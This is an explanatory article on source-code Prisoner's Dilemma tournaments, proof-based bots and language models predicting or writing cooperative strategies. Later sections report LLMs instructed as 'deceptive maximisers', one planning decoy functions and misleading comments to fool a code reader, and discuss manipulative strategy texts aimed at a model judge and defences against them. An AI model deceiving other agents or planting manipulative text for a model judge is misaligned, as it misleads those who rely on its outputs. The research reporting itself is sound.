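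The same happens when three programs defect in a circle, X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X, with no other defections among them. If X is good, Y must be bad, because X defects against it. A bad program must defect against a good one, and Y defects only against Z, so Z must be good. But Z defects against X, which makes Z bad. Assuming X is bad leads to a similar contradiction. Two programs that defect only against each other pose the opposite problem. There are two consistent answers, because either program can be the aggressor and the other the justified punisher.

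A program that tried to decide whether a defection was excusable by running the other programs could run forever, because to judge X it would have to judge Y, and to judge Y it might have to judge X again. Models of indirect reciprocity avoid this because each act happens at a particular time, and observers judge it by the recipient's reputation at that time.

An author could imitate this by calling every program good at first and then applying the rule a fixed number of times, each time using the previous verdicts. FairBot is bad after the first pass, because DefectBot still counted as good, and good from the second pass onwards. CUPOD is bad after one pass, good after two, bad after three, and so on, so two programs that use this method can disagree about it merely because one makes an even number of passes and the other an odd number.

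### Programs with different standards

Even when the verdicts settle, two programs may apply different rules. Suppose L follows simple standing and S follows stern judging, and both know that A cooperates with a defector.

1. L considers A good, because simple standing never condemns cooperation.
2. S considers A bad, because A cooperates with a bad program. S therefore defects against A.
3. L sees that S defects against a good program, so L considers S bad.
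4. S sees that L cooperates with A, a bad program, so S considers L bad.

L and S therefore defect against each other needlessly, since each would have cooperated with a cooperator that met its own standard. Both standards belong to the leading eight, and each works well in a population where everyone shares it. The clash between PrudentBot and the CooperateBot test has the same cause.

L can tell from S's code that S defects against A on principle and would cooperate with a program that treated A more harshly. L's author could excuse any defection that the other program's own standard permits. But that would also excuse CliqueBot, whose standard permits defection against everything except its copies, and DefectBot, whose standard permits defection against everyone. To avoid this, the author would have to name the acceptable standards, which amounts to listing trusted programs, and another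 author might leave some of those standards out.

A program can avoid making such judgements by looking only at how its opponent treats it. People in models of indirect reciprocity rely on reputation because they rarely meet the same person twice and cannot foresee who will help them. FairBot can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't need information about third parties to protect itself. But other programs can still judge FairBot by which programs it cooperates with. If S considered CooperateBot bad for cooperating with DefectBot, S would defect against FairBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

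## How the triggers fared in two populations of programs

How well a trigger works depends on which programs it meets, as the comparison of PrudentBot with FairBot showed. Two populations give some idea of how triggers perform against a mix of programs. The first consists of the entrants in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code. The second is a library of eight programs, some taken from that tournament, that Duclaux and colleagues assembled in 2026.

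### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entrant submitted one program in the programming language Scheme. Each program played one round against every other entry and had ten seconds to read its opponent's code and choose an action. The entry with the most points won half a bitcoin.

A program could also fail, by crashing or by running out of time. It then got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff of someone facing a defector:

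| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player fails** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mennen wanted to make sure that nobody would gain by writing a program that failed or by making an opponent fail. If neither program fails, player $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = 1 + 2c_j - c_i$$

A cooperator still gives up 1, but the other player gains 2 instead of 3. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it increases the other player's probability of cooperating by more than one half, compared with one third under the earlier payoffs.

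### Random programs at the top

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's program, which defected 80% of the time, won with 39 points. The next two entrants, rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT, each submitted a program that defected 50% of the time.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Three CooperateBots that always acted alike scored 24, 26 and 28. Each match had only one round and only first place won a prize, so an author had a reason to prefer a program whose score varied a lot. When a participant later reran the tournament 100 times to average out the luck, the two coin-tossers fell to sixth and seventh place, and an entry by Quinn that had tied for seventh took the lead.

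| Entry | When it cooperated | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns | Opponents that cooperated with it in the reruns, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 | 10.0 |
| **selbram** | Never | 34 | 36.15 | 8.1 |
| **Margaret Sy** | 20% of the time | 39 | 34.95 | 9.5 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Half the time | 36 | 32.48 | 11.2 |
| **rpglover64** | Half the time | 38 | 32.03 | 11.0 |
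| **CooperateBot** | Always | 24 | 26.12 | 13.1 |

The last column follows from the mean scores. A program that cooperates in $m$ of its 20 matches, and whose opponents cooperate in $n$ of them, scores $20 + 2n - m$. (The figure for selbram assumes that this entry never cooperated in the reruns, as in the original run.)

Programs that defected more lost some cooperation, so a few of the triggers in the field were working. But compared with selbram's entry, CooperateBot got five more opponents to cooperate, which gained it 10 points, and gave up 20 points by cooperating in every match. Its cooperation raised the average opponent's probability of cooperating by about one quarter, half the increase needed to offset the points it gave up.

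Part of the reason is that many opponents never retaliated. In the original run, selbram's program defected every time and scored 34 points, which means that seven opponents cooperated with it. A participant who checked those seven found that all but two would have cooperated with any DefectBot. The exceptions were Sy's random program, which happened to cooperate, and an entry by HonoreDB.

### Cooperating only with CooperateBots

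Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. Quinn was hoping to exploit the CooperateBot test, which a program can pass by cooperating with CooperateBot alone. The plan seems to have worked. In the reruns, about two more opponents cooperated with Quinn's program than with selbram's. That is worth 4 points, and cooperating with three CooperateBots costs 3, which accounts for Quinn's lead of about one point. (The two programs differed in other ways too, so the test may not explain the whole difference.)

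Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would need 18 seconds, exceeding the time limit. Quinn assumed that such an opponent would otherwise discover the defection and defect as well. Quinn gets 1 point in either case, but the opponent gets 0 if it fails and 1 if it defects. HonoreDB's entry, which ran every opponent twice, timed out in this way. Under Mennen's payoffs, an author who cares only about their own points has no incentive to make an opponent fail, but in a contest for first place, lowering a rival's score also helps.

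### A test for simulators that nobody passed

The program that selbram submitted never cooperated, so it was in effect a DefectBot, but it was meant to be a copycat, which runs its opponent and returns the same action. It also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. The tournament gave each program its opponent's code but not its own, so a program had to generate its own text by quining before it could run an opponent against itself. A program that could do this was probably a real simulator. The check was supposed to spare simulators and make selbram's entry defect against CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents. Selbram expected many copycats and a lot of mutual cooperation.

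HonoreDB guessed at a likely reason, and selbram confirmed that the check required the opponent to produce a perfect copy of itself. The first copy a program generates often behaves the same as the original but has slightly different text, and only the later copies are identical to each other. Some simulators also changed their copies on purpose. A tutorial that circulated before the deadline recommended putting a counter in the program and lowering it by one in each copy, so that the chain of simulations would end. A program that followed this advice did simulate its opponent, but the text of its copy differed from its own.

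A check meant to detect a kind of behaviour instead reacted to small differences in text, much like CliqueBot. The false alarms did selbram little harm because there were few simulators to cooperate with. One participant who went through the code counted only four long programs, one of them selbram's. Another of the four, by nshepperd, crashed whenever it ran an opponent that also ran other code. Against these entrants, a copycat that had accidentally become a DefectBot could come second.

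BloodyShrimp, whose program came fourth in the reruns, tried to exploit the same irregularity in other people's copies. The program recorded the length of its opponent's code and defected if the opponent then passed on a version of a different length. BloodyShrimp reasoned that most opponents would change length only once, so they would see the program cooperate when they simulated it. But the exploit instead mostly caught simple programs that used a test like the one in the tournament's sample entry.

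### Triggers that look for a word

The entry that came last in both the original run and the reruns searched its opponent's code for certain words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with an ordinary DefectBot because a DefectBot's code has none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread". An author can add or avoid a word without changing what a program does, so this trigger gives almost no protection.

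Oesterheld told Filan that many entries relied on simple features of the text and that the resulting dynamics were partly nonsense. He thought he remembered that the winner defected but contained words that other programs searched for. That description fits selbram's entry better than Sy's, which chose at random.

Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site, where many programs cooperated if they saw a string that announced cooperation. He doubted this made sense on reflection, but thought simple checks of the text were better than nothing for authors who couldn't fit a proper analysis into a very short program. The rules also allowed each person to enter three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated with his favourite and defected against everyone else. Mennen had ruled this out in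 the earlier tournament by allowing only one entry per person.

### What the entrants expected

Several authors lost points because they guessed wrong about the field. nshepperd started from a variation of PrudentBot but removed the requirement that opponents defect against DefectBot, to avoid provoking programs that protect CooperateBots. nshepperd later thought removing it had been a mistake, because the field included three CooperateBots.

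One entrant submitted a CooperateBot because it had ranked fairly high in a simulation of the tournament, which used strategies that people had described in the discussion. It did well there because many of those strategies tested their opponents against CooperateBot. Another entrant expected the more complicated programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot but not with each other. In the real tournament, about 13 of CooperateBot's 20 opponents cooperated with it, but it still came sixteenth in the reruns.

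One reader concluded that the people who tried hardest had prepared for others like themselves and neglected the simple programs. The reader thought a program could have won easily by defecting against opponents that didn't read its code and doing something hard to exploit against the rest. BloodyShrimp replied that some missed chances against simple programs were side effects of tricks aimed at complicated ones.

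The 100 reruns remove most of the luck from the random moves, but they use the same 21 programs each time, so they can't show what would happen with a different field, or with the same authors once they had seen the results. Several readers expected random programs to do badly in a second tournament because people would write programs to detect them. Since no entry played its own copy, the scores also left out cooperation between copies, which is the main strength of CliqueBot and DUPOC. Knight and colleagues put the number of possible strategies in Axelrod's repeated game on the order of $2^{10^{120}}$, so any single tournament contains only a tiny sample.

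### Eight programs with known outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues did not hold a tournament. They proved what each program in their library does against each of the others, then studied which programs players would choose and which would spread. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and the CooperateBot test, which they call TitForTatBot. The other three programs also judge an opponent by how it treats third parties:

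- *DBot* runs the opponent against DefectBot and takes the opposite action.
- *OBot* cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- *EBot* cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot and cooperate with at least one of two others, CooperateBot and a copycat.

Each entry in the table is the row player's payoff, calculated with the same payoffs as the earlier sections and the same large proof limit for DUPOC and CUPOD. The last column is the row player's average against all eight programs, including a copy of itself.

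| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot test | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **CooperateBot test** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.625 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
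| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.875 |

DBot does worst. Like PrudentBot, it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, but it doesn't check how the opponent treats DBot itself. DefectBot passes because it defects against its own copy, so DBot cooperates with it and gets −1.

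OBot defects against DUPOC, CUPOD and its own copy because all three defect against DefectBot, and it makes no exception for retaliation. These conflicts are needless, since OBot cooperates with CooperateBot. OBot also exploits the CooperateBot test, which cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

DUPOC has the highest average score and does at least as well as the CooperateBot test against every program in the table. But some of its points come from false alarms. DBot, EBot and CUPOD all cooperate with DUPOC, but it fails to find a proof that they will, so it defects and gets 3 points from each.

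Two of those results are uncertain. DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC's search fails when it faces DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would need a short proof of that failure, and whether such a proof exists is an open question. The table assumes there isn't one. If there is, DUPOC gets 2 from DBot and EBot instead of 3, and its average falls to 1.625, the same as the CooperateBot test's.

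### Which programs players would choose

Duclaux and colleagues looked for equilibria in which each player chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random. They found 21 basic equilibria, from which one can construct all the others by mixing. These form three groups:

| Group | Programs chosen | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, the CooperateBot test or both | 1 | 2 |
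| **Partial cooperation** | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | DefectBot, alone or mixed with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. To see why, suppose one player chooses CooperateBot with probability $x$, the CooperateBot test with probability $z$, and DUPOC otherwise. All three programs cooperate with each other, so the second player gets 2 by choosing any of them. The mixture can be part of an equilibrium only if no other program would get the second player more than 2.

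1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so $3x$ must be at most 2.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from the CooperateBot test and nothing from DUPOC, so $2x + 3z$ must be at most 2.
3. The least DUPOC that satisfies both conditions is the mixture with $x = 2/3$ and $z = 2/9$, which leaves 1/9 for DUPOC.

DUPOC protects the other two programs because it does not cooperate with DefectBot or OBot. Even a modest probability of meeting it makes exploiting the others unprofitable.

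### Which programs spread

An equilibrium shows where players have no reason to change, but not how they get there. To study this, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that meet at random, as in their experiments on partial information. The share $x_i$ of program $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(f_i - \bar{f})$$

where $f_i$ is the program's average payoff in the current population and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all programs.

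All 1,000 populations, which started with random shares of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and the CooperateBot test both survived too. DUPOC was the only survivor in eight runs.

The survivors all earn 2 from each other, so the simulations give no reason to prefer one to another. They differ in which programs could invade if one of them took over the whole population:

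- DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, from each of which they get 3.
- OBot can invade a population of programs that use the CooperateBot test, where it also gets 3.
- No program in the library earns more than 2 against DUPOC, so none has an advantage over a population of DUPOCs.
- In a population of CUPODs, which get 0 from each other, every program except DefectBot and OBot would earn more than the residents.

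CooperateBot and the CooperateBot test can still enter a population of DUPOCs, because they do as well there as DUPOC does. If random changes then raised the share of CooperateBots above two thirds, DefectBot could return. The simulations leave out such changes, since every program's share depends only on its payoff and a program that has disappeared never comes back.

### Adding a program aimed at DUPOC

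The results change somewhat with the library. Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD, and DupocTrollBot, which defects only against programs whose code is exactly DUPOC's. With the resulting library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and 2.3% were still at full defection when the simulations ended.

DupocTrollBot causes the difference because it cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 3 from it, while DUPOC gets 0 from it. This can let DefectBot spread until DUPOC is rare. In a population of DefectBots and OBots, DUPOC earns points only against copies of itself. Its average payoff is $2y$, where $y$ is its share of the population, so it grows extremely slowly when $y$ is tiny.

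All sampled populations reached full cooperation again when the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID. CIMCIC acts like DUPOC against all eight original programs, but its text is different, so DupocTrollBot does not defect against it. If no short enough proof exists, CIMCIC exploits DupocTrollBot, as DefectBot does. A population with two strict programs whose code differs is therefore harder to disrupt, because a troll that recognises one by its text may miss the other.

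Removing CUPOD from the original library did not change the share of populations that reached full cooperation. It mattered more whether DUPOC can find the short proofs it needs to cooperate with DBot and EBot, which is an open question. If it can, 95.9% of the sampled populations reach full cooperation instead of all of them, and the rest are still at full defection at the end. DUPOC scores lower against these two programs when it cooperates with them, so its false alarms had been helping it spread.

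### Why defectors did well in one population and not the other

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so comparing how a population treats them shows how strongly it responds to defection. In the library, five of the eight programs cooperate with CooperateBot and two cooperate with DefectBot. Cooperating therefore raises an opponent's probability of cooperating by three eighths, slightly more than the one third needed to make cooperation worthwhile. In the tournament, the increase was about one quarter, which is too little under either set of payoffs.

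The payoffs matter too. If the library's programs played for the tournament's payoffs, DefectBot would average 1.5 and CooperateBot 1.25. DUPOC would still come first, with 2.125, because it can act differently against different opponents.

Some of the same triggers may have appeared in both populations, because DBot, EBot and OBot in the library seem to be the tournament entries labelled D, E and O, judging by the letters and a participant's description of O. If so, the three finished in the same order in both populations. In the tournament reruns, O came eighth, E tenth and D twentieth. In the library, OBot averages 1.375, EBot 0.875 and DBot 0.

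The library also has no program that chooses at random, as the winner of the original tournament did. Duclaux and colleagues defend the library's small size by pointing out that adding strictly dominated programs, which do worse than some alternative against every opponent, would not change the equilibria. But their own experiment with the trolls shows that other additions can change which equilibrium a population reaches. DUPOC would probably do fine against a program that tosses a coin, because it could not prove that the program would cooperate and so would defect.

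DUPOC's success depends even more on having enough time. Duclaux and colleagues worked out its actions by proving theorems about it, because running its search would be impractical. With the same search limit, DUPOC would have timed out in the 2013 tournament. If the limit had been low enough for its alphabetical search to finish in ten seconds, it would have found few proofs, if any, and played much like DefectBot, so it might well have finished near the top of that field.

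## Language models that judge each other's written strategies

People who wrote programs for the 2013 tournament had to choose between proofs that would have taken too long and keyword searches that revealed little. A language model can instead read a few hundred lines of code in seconds and predict whether the program will cooperate, without proving anything or running the code. It can also read a strategy written in plain English. However, its predictions are not guaranteed to be right.

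### Predicting cooperation from code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how often such predictions are correct. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines. A model reads each program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, which is in effect the CooperateBot test extended to ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to get the correct answers.

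A model might get the answer from a comment or from a name such as "TitForTat", so there are three versions of the code:

- The *original* version keeps all names and comments.
- The *masked* version has no comments, and neutral labels replace the names of the strategies.
- In the *obfuscated* version, random strings also replace the names of functions, variables and parameters.

Ten of the models answered twice, once with an immediate yes or no and once after reasoning step by step. The other two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, always reason before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

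| Model | Original, immediate answer | Original, after reasoning | Masked, after reasoning | Obfuscated, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | – | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **Kimi K2** | 80.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 81.7 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 78.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (72B)** | 59.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 72.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 78.8 |
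| **Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B)** | 68.5 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | – | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **GPT-4.1 Nano** | 60.2 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 49.4 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| **Mistral Small (24B)** | 40.2 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 56.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The ten models' average accuracy rose from 65% to 83% when they reasoned before answering. Masking names made almost no difference, so the models were not just recognising famous strategies by name. Even after reasoning, all ten did worse on obfuscated code, and their average error rate rose from 17% to 24%. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this effect minor too, but that is fair only for the best models.

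The models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that make random choices, though some of these errors may not be misreadings. A program that cooperates with probability 95% in each round has only a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting. If the correct answer comes from a single run, even a reader who understood the program perfectly would be wrong about it 40% of the time.

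These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The scores also combine false alarms with misses, which have different consequences. The programs in SPARC react only to earlier moves, whereas in a program game the opponent's action may depend on the reader's own code, which makes it harder to predict.

### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs that could read each other's code. Two copies of Kimi K2 played ten matches in a row. Before each match, both wrote a new program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's current code and the moves so far. When writing it, the model had seen the full history and the opponent's code from the previous match, but not the opponent's new code.

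Each copy had one of three instructions. *Payoff maximisers* were told to get the highest score. *Cooperative maximisers* were told to do this as cooperatively as possible and without deception, but could defend themselves. *Deceptive maximisers* could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and get 1 point for each coin they collect. Taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points, so it counts as defecting.

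The results are payoffs rather than cooperation rates, so they show the effect on cooperation only indirectly. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative maximisers. The other two types exploited the cooperative maximisers only moderately, and the deceptive maximisers did not do much better than their opponents.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative maximisers mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive maximisers attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Payoff maximisers mixed defence with exploitation. From the second match on, only 9.9% of the responses showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. These labels, too, are judgements made by reading, and GPT-4o could see each author's written plan, which the opponent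 never saw.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the types that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on cooperative maximisers or on deceptive ones, depending on its initial mix of types. The researchers suggest cooperative maximisers did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like Tit for Tat are effective and easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

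Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how much the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions. The influence was greatest in the first match and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models abandoned code analysis and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. That makes sense when a program can observe its opponent's moves for ten rounds, but most of these results are therefore about retaliation against earlier moves, not about one-shot games.

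### What the programs looked for

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured code access only by whether the opponent's text affects a program's decision. This measure covers both programs that searched for words and programs that analysed behaviour, and they did not count how many did each. The instructions pointed the models to tools for searching text and for parsing code into its grammatical parts.

One program from the Coin Game used a trigger that was easy to evade. The trigger checked whether the opponent's code accounted for the grid's wraparound edges. A deceptive maximiser read the program and noted that this check revealed nothing about how the opponent chose its moves. It planned to predict the first program's next move and hide that it was doing so. It would reuse the first program's functions to make its own code look familiar, add a decoy function with a harmless name, and describe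 its method in the comments as a simple rule.

The model had found a good way to fool a reader who relies on names and comments, but the program it submitted has neither the decoy nor the comments. The instructions for writing the code ruled out comments, and the part that predicts the opponent's move is in plain view.

In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were to cooperate with similar programs, even if the texts were not identical. The instructions suggested several clues:

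- Code that seems to look for its own text in the opponent's program may be a sign of cooperation.
- The program could count how often the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear.
- Code of fewer than five lines is probably a simple strategy and may deserve cooperation, while very long and complex code calls for caution.

If the clues were inconclusive, the program was to use a strategy such as Tit for Tat.

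All of these clues are easy to fake. DefectBot fits in two lines, so it would pass as a simple strategy, and an author can add the word "COOPERATE" as often as they like. The caution about long code mildly punishes code that is hard to analyse, and it would mostly penalise authors who had written a careful analysis of their own.

Pairs of these programs played 20 rounds in each of ten runs and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 of 306 times. But Tit for Tat would also keep cooperation going once it had started, so we can learn little about the clues from these numbers. The programs also never played against a defector, so the experiment could reveal false alarms but not misses.

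### Strategies in plain language

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a forum post from November 2025, announced a tournament in which participants describe their strategies in a few paragraphs of ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one strategy is the *dictator* and divides a fixed sum (60 units in the published rounds) between itself and a *recipient*. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both texts and follows the dictator's strategy to decide the split. Each strategy is also a recipient many times. In a later version, the dictator can only share equally or take everything.

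Utility is logarithmic in the amount received, so the first 30 units are worth more than the next 30. If $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$ units, sharing costs the dictator $u(60) - u(30)$ and gives the recipient $u(30) - u(0)$, which is more. Two such decisions, one by each player, therefore make a Prisoner's Dilemma. If utility were just the number of units, sharing would only move 30 units from one player to the other, and the two players together would gain nothing from it. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the scoring needs some adjustment. Adding one unit before taking the logarithm, for example, would make the recipient's gain about five times the dictator's cost.)

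Many of the strategies in the published rounds resemble programs from the formal literature:

| Strategy | Shares with | Closest formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend-to-all** | Everyone | CooperateBot |
| **Tiger** | Nobody | DefectBot |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Other conditional cooperators | Danielson's reciprocal cooperation |
| **Intelligence** | Strategies whose decision depends on who the recipient is | Defecting against programs that never read their opponent's code |
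| **Anti-exploiter** | Strategies that aim for some kind of cooperation, and not only with their own copies | None |
| **Chivalry** | Strategies that would share with someone who always shares | The CooperateBot test |
| **Universalizability** | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | None |
| **Hard-line** | Strategies that share with it if and only if it shares with them | PrudentBot |

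Several of these conditions concern third parties. Hard-line, much like stern judging, also punishes strategies that are generous to selfish ones. Universalizability bases its decision on how the recipient's copies would treat each other. It would therefore share with a strategy that shares only with its own copies, and that strategy would take everything. Anti-exploiter's condition about copies is meant to exclude such strategies.

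The published rounds reproduce some of the disagreements between formal programs. Conditional cooperator and Intelligence took all 60 units from Friend-to-all, while Anti-exploiter and Universalizability shared with it. Hard-line took everything from Chivalry, a conflict like the one between PrudentBot and the CooperateBot test. Hard-line's principles require it to take from anyone who always shares, because they are generous to selfish strategies. Chivalry should therefore take from Hard-line too.

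The model's decisions are harder to check than a formal program's, because a program's action follows from its text, while the model's decision also depends on how it interprets the text. For example, Hard-line and Universalizability shared with each other. On a strict reading, Hard-line arguably should not have shared, because Universalizability's decision depends on how Hard-line's copies treat each other. Hard-line could have made an exception and taken everything from Universalizability alone without losing anything. JustBot has the same weakness as Universalizability. A looser reading, on which Universalizability is a cooperative strategy that refuses to share with selfish ones, supports the model's decision.

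Plain language does solve some problems that formal programs have. Conditional cooperator's definition allows for paraphrases and synonyms, so a change of wording should not cause a conflict the way an added comment does between two CliqueBots. Anti-exploiter can refer to what a strategy aims for, which would be hard to define in code. The same model plays every strategy, so different limits on time or proof length are less likely to cause a conflict between players.

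A commenter expected the game to become a contest of adversarial writing, in which the best strategy would be a text that makes the model favour it regardless of the other side's strategy, and proposed going back to programs. Someone replied that the organisers review strategies by hand and reject clear attempts to manipulate the model. The same person called the program approach unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is too complex for them to analyse. In theory DUPOC is an exception, but its search takes too long to run.

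The organisers also present the recipient's strategy as a list of numbered, quoted lines and tell the model to follow only the dictator's strategy. This presumably makes the model less likely to mistake the recipient's text for an instruction. Manipulative text is a new way to evade a trigger. DUPOC proves theorems about its opponent's code, so a comment in that code cannot make it cooperate.

In Ledger, a tournament run by the AI company Softmax, models judge each other by their actions. Eight models play one-shot games in changing pairs, and every move goes on a public record under the player's permanent alias. Manipulative text is less of a problem there, but a player can assess an opponent only by its past moves, as in indirect reciprocity.

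### Models that write a reply to a known program

A model can also read the opponent's code and then write a program that doesn't read any code itself. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini do this for two players in turn. While one player's program stayed fixed, the model read it and wrote the best reply it could find for the other player, then revised that reply using error messages and the results of trial games.

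In three simple coordination games, the two players quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these, the Climbing Game, each player gets 11 if they coordinate on the best pair of actions but loses 30 for some mismatches. The method was less reliable in a foraging game, where two players on a grid must pick up food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average varied a lot and fell in the later stages.

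The players in these games have a common interest, so neither has a reason to defect, and the experiments don't test a trigger. The method would also fail in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs it writes don't read code, so the best reply to any of them is to defect, even if their author read the other side's code beforehand.

### How accurate a reader has to be

A program that asks a model for its judgement can be useful even if the model makes mistakes. Suppose that it cooperates if the model predicts cooperation, and otherwise defects. Let $f$ be the probability that the model mistakes a cooperator for a defector, and $m$ the probability that it mistakes a defector for a cooperator. With the payoffs from the earlier sections, a cooperator earns $3(1-f) - 1$ against this program and a defector earns $3m$. Cooperating is better if

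$$1 - f - m > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If both error rates are 12%, which was o4-mini's overall error rate on masked code, the left side is 0.76. A reader that makes both errors equally often gives its opponents a reason to cooperate if it is right more than two thirds of the time. After reasoning, every model in the SPARC table was above that level, except the smallest Qwen model on obfuscated code.

Suppose two such programs meet, and each model has a 12% chance of mistaking the other program for a defector. If the errors are independent, both programs cooperate 77% of the time and both defect 1% of the time. Otherwise, one exploits the other. If both programs use the same model and it makes the same mistakes about both, they both cooperate 88% of the time and both defect needlessly 12% of the time.

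A model may also give different answers about the same text, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A program could ask twice and cooperate only if both answers predict cooperation. If each answer has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, this reduces misses to about 1% but raises false alarms to 23%. Asking again doesn't help if the model misreads the text the same way every time.

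The bigger problem is that nobody wrote the SPARC programs to mislead a model. If $f$ is 12%, a disguised defector earns more than an honest cooperator once $m$ exceeds about 55%. An author who knows which model will read the code can try many disguises on it and submit the one that works best. The masked and obfuscated versions of SPARC don't test for such disguises, because they remove accurate names without adding false ones. A harder test would include a defector whose names and comments all describe a cooperator.

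Formal proofs could guard against this kind of deception. Duclaux and colleagues point out that Lean, the proof-checking software they used, can check a generated proof independently. A model could therefore read the opponent's code and write a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and the program would cooperate only if Lean accepted the proof. If the proof system is sound, a misleading comment could still cause a false alarm by distracting the model from a proof that exists, but it could not cause a miss.

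A model would probably find many proofs much faster than DUPOC's alphabetical search. But the argument that two DUPOCs cooperate assumes that the search finds every proof within the limit. A model can overlook one, so two programs that rely on models to find proofs might still defect against each other. Having each program try a known proof first could reduce this risk. These proof-based methods would not work for the strategies in the Open Strategy Dictator Game, because what those strategies do depends on how a model reads them.
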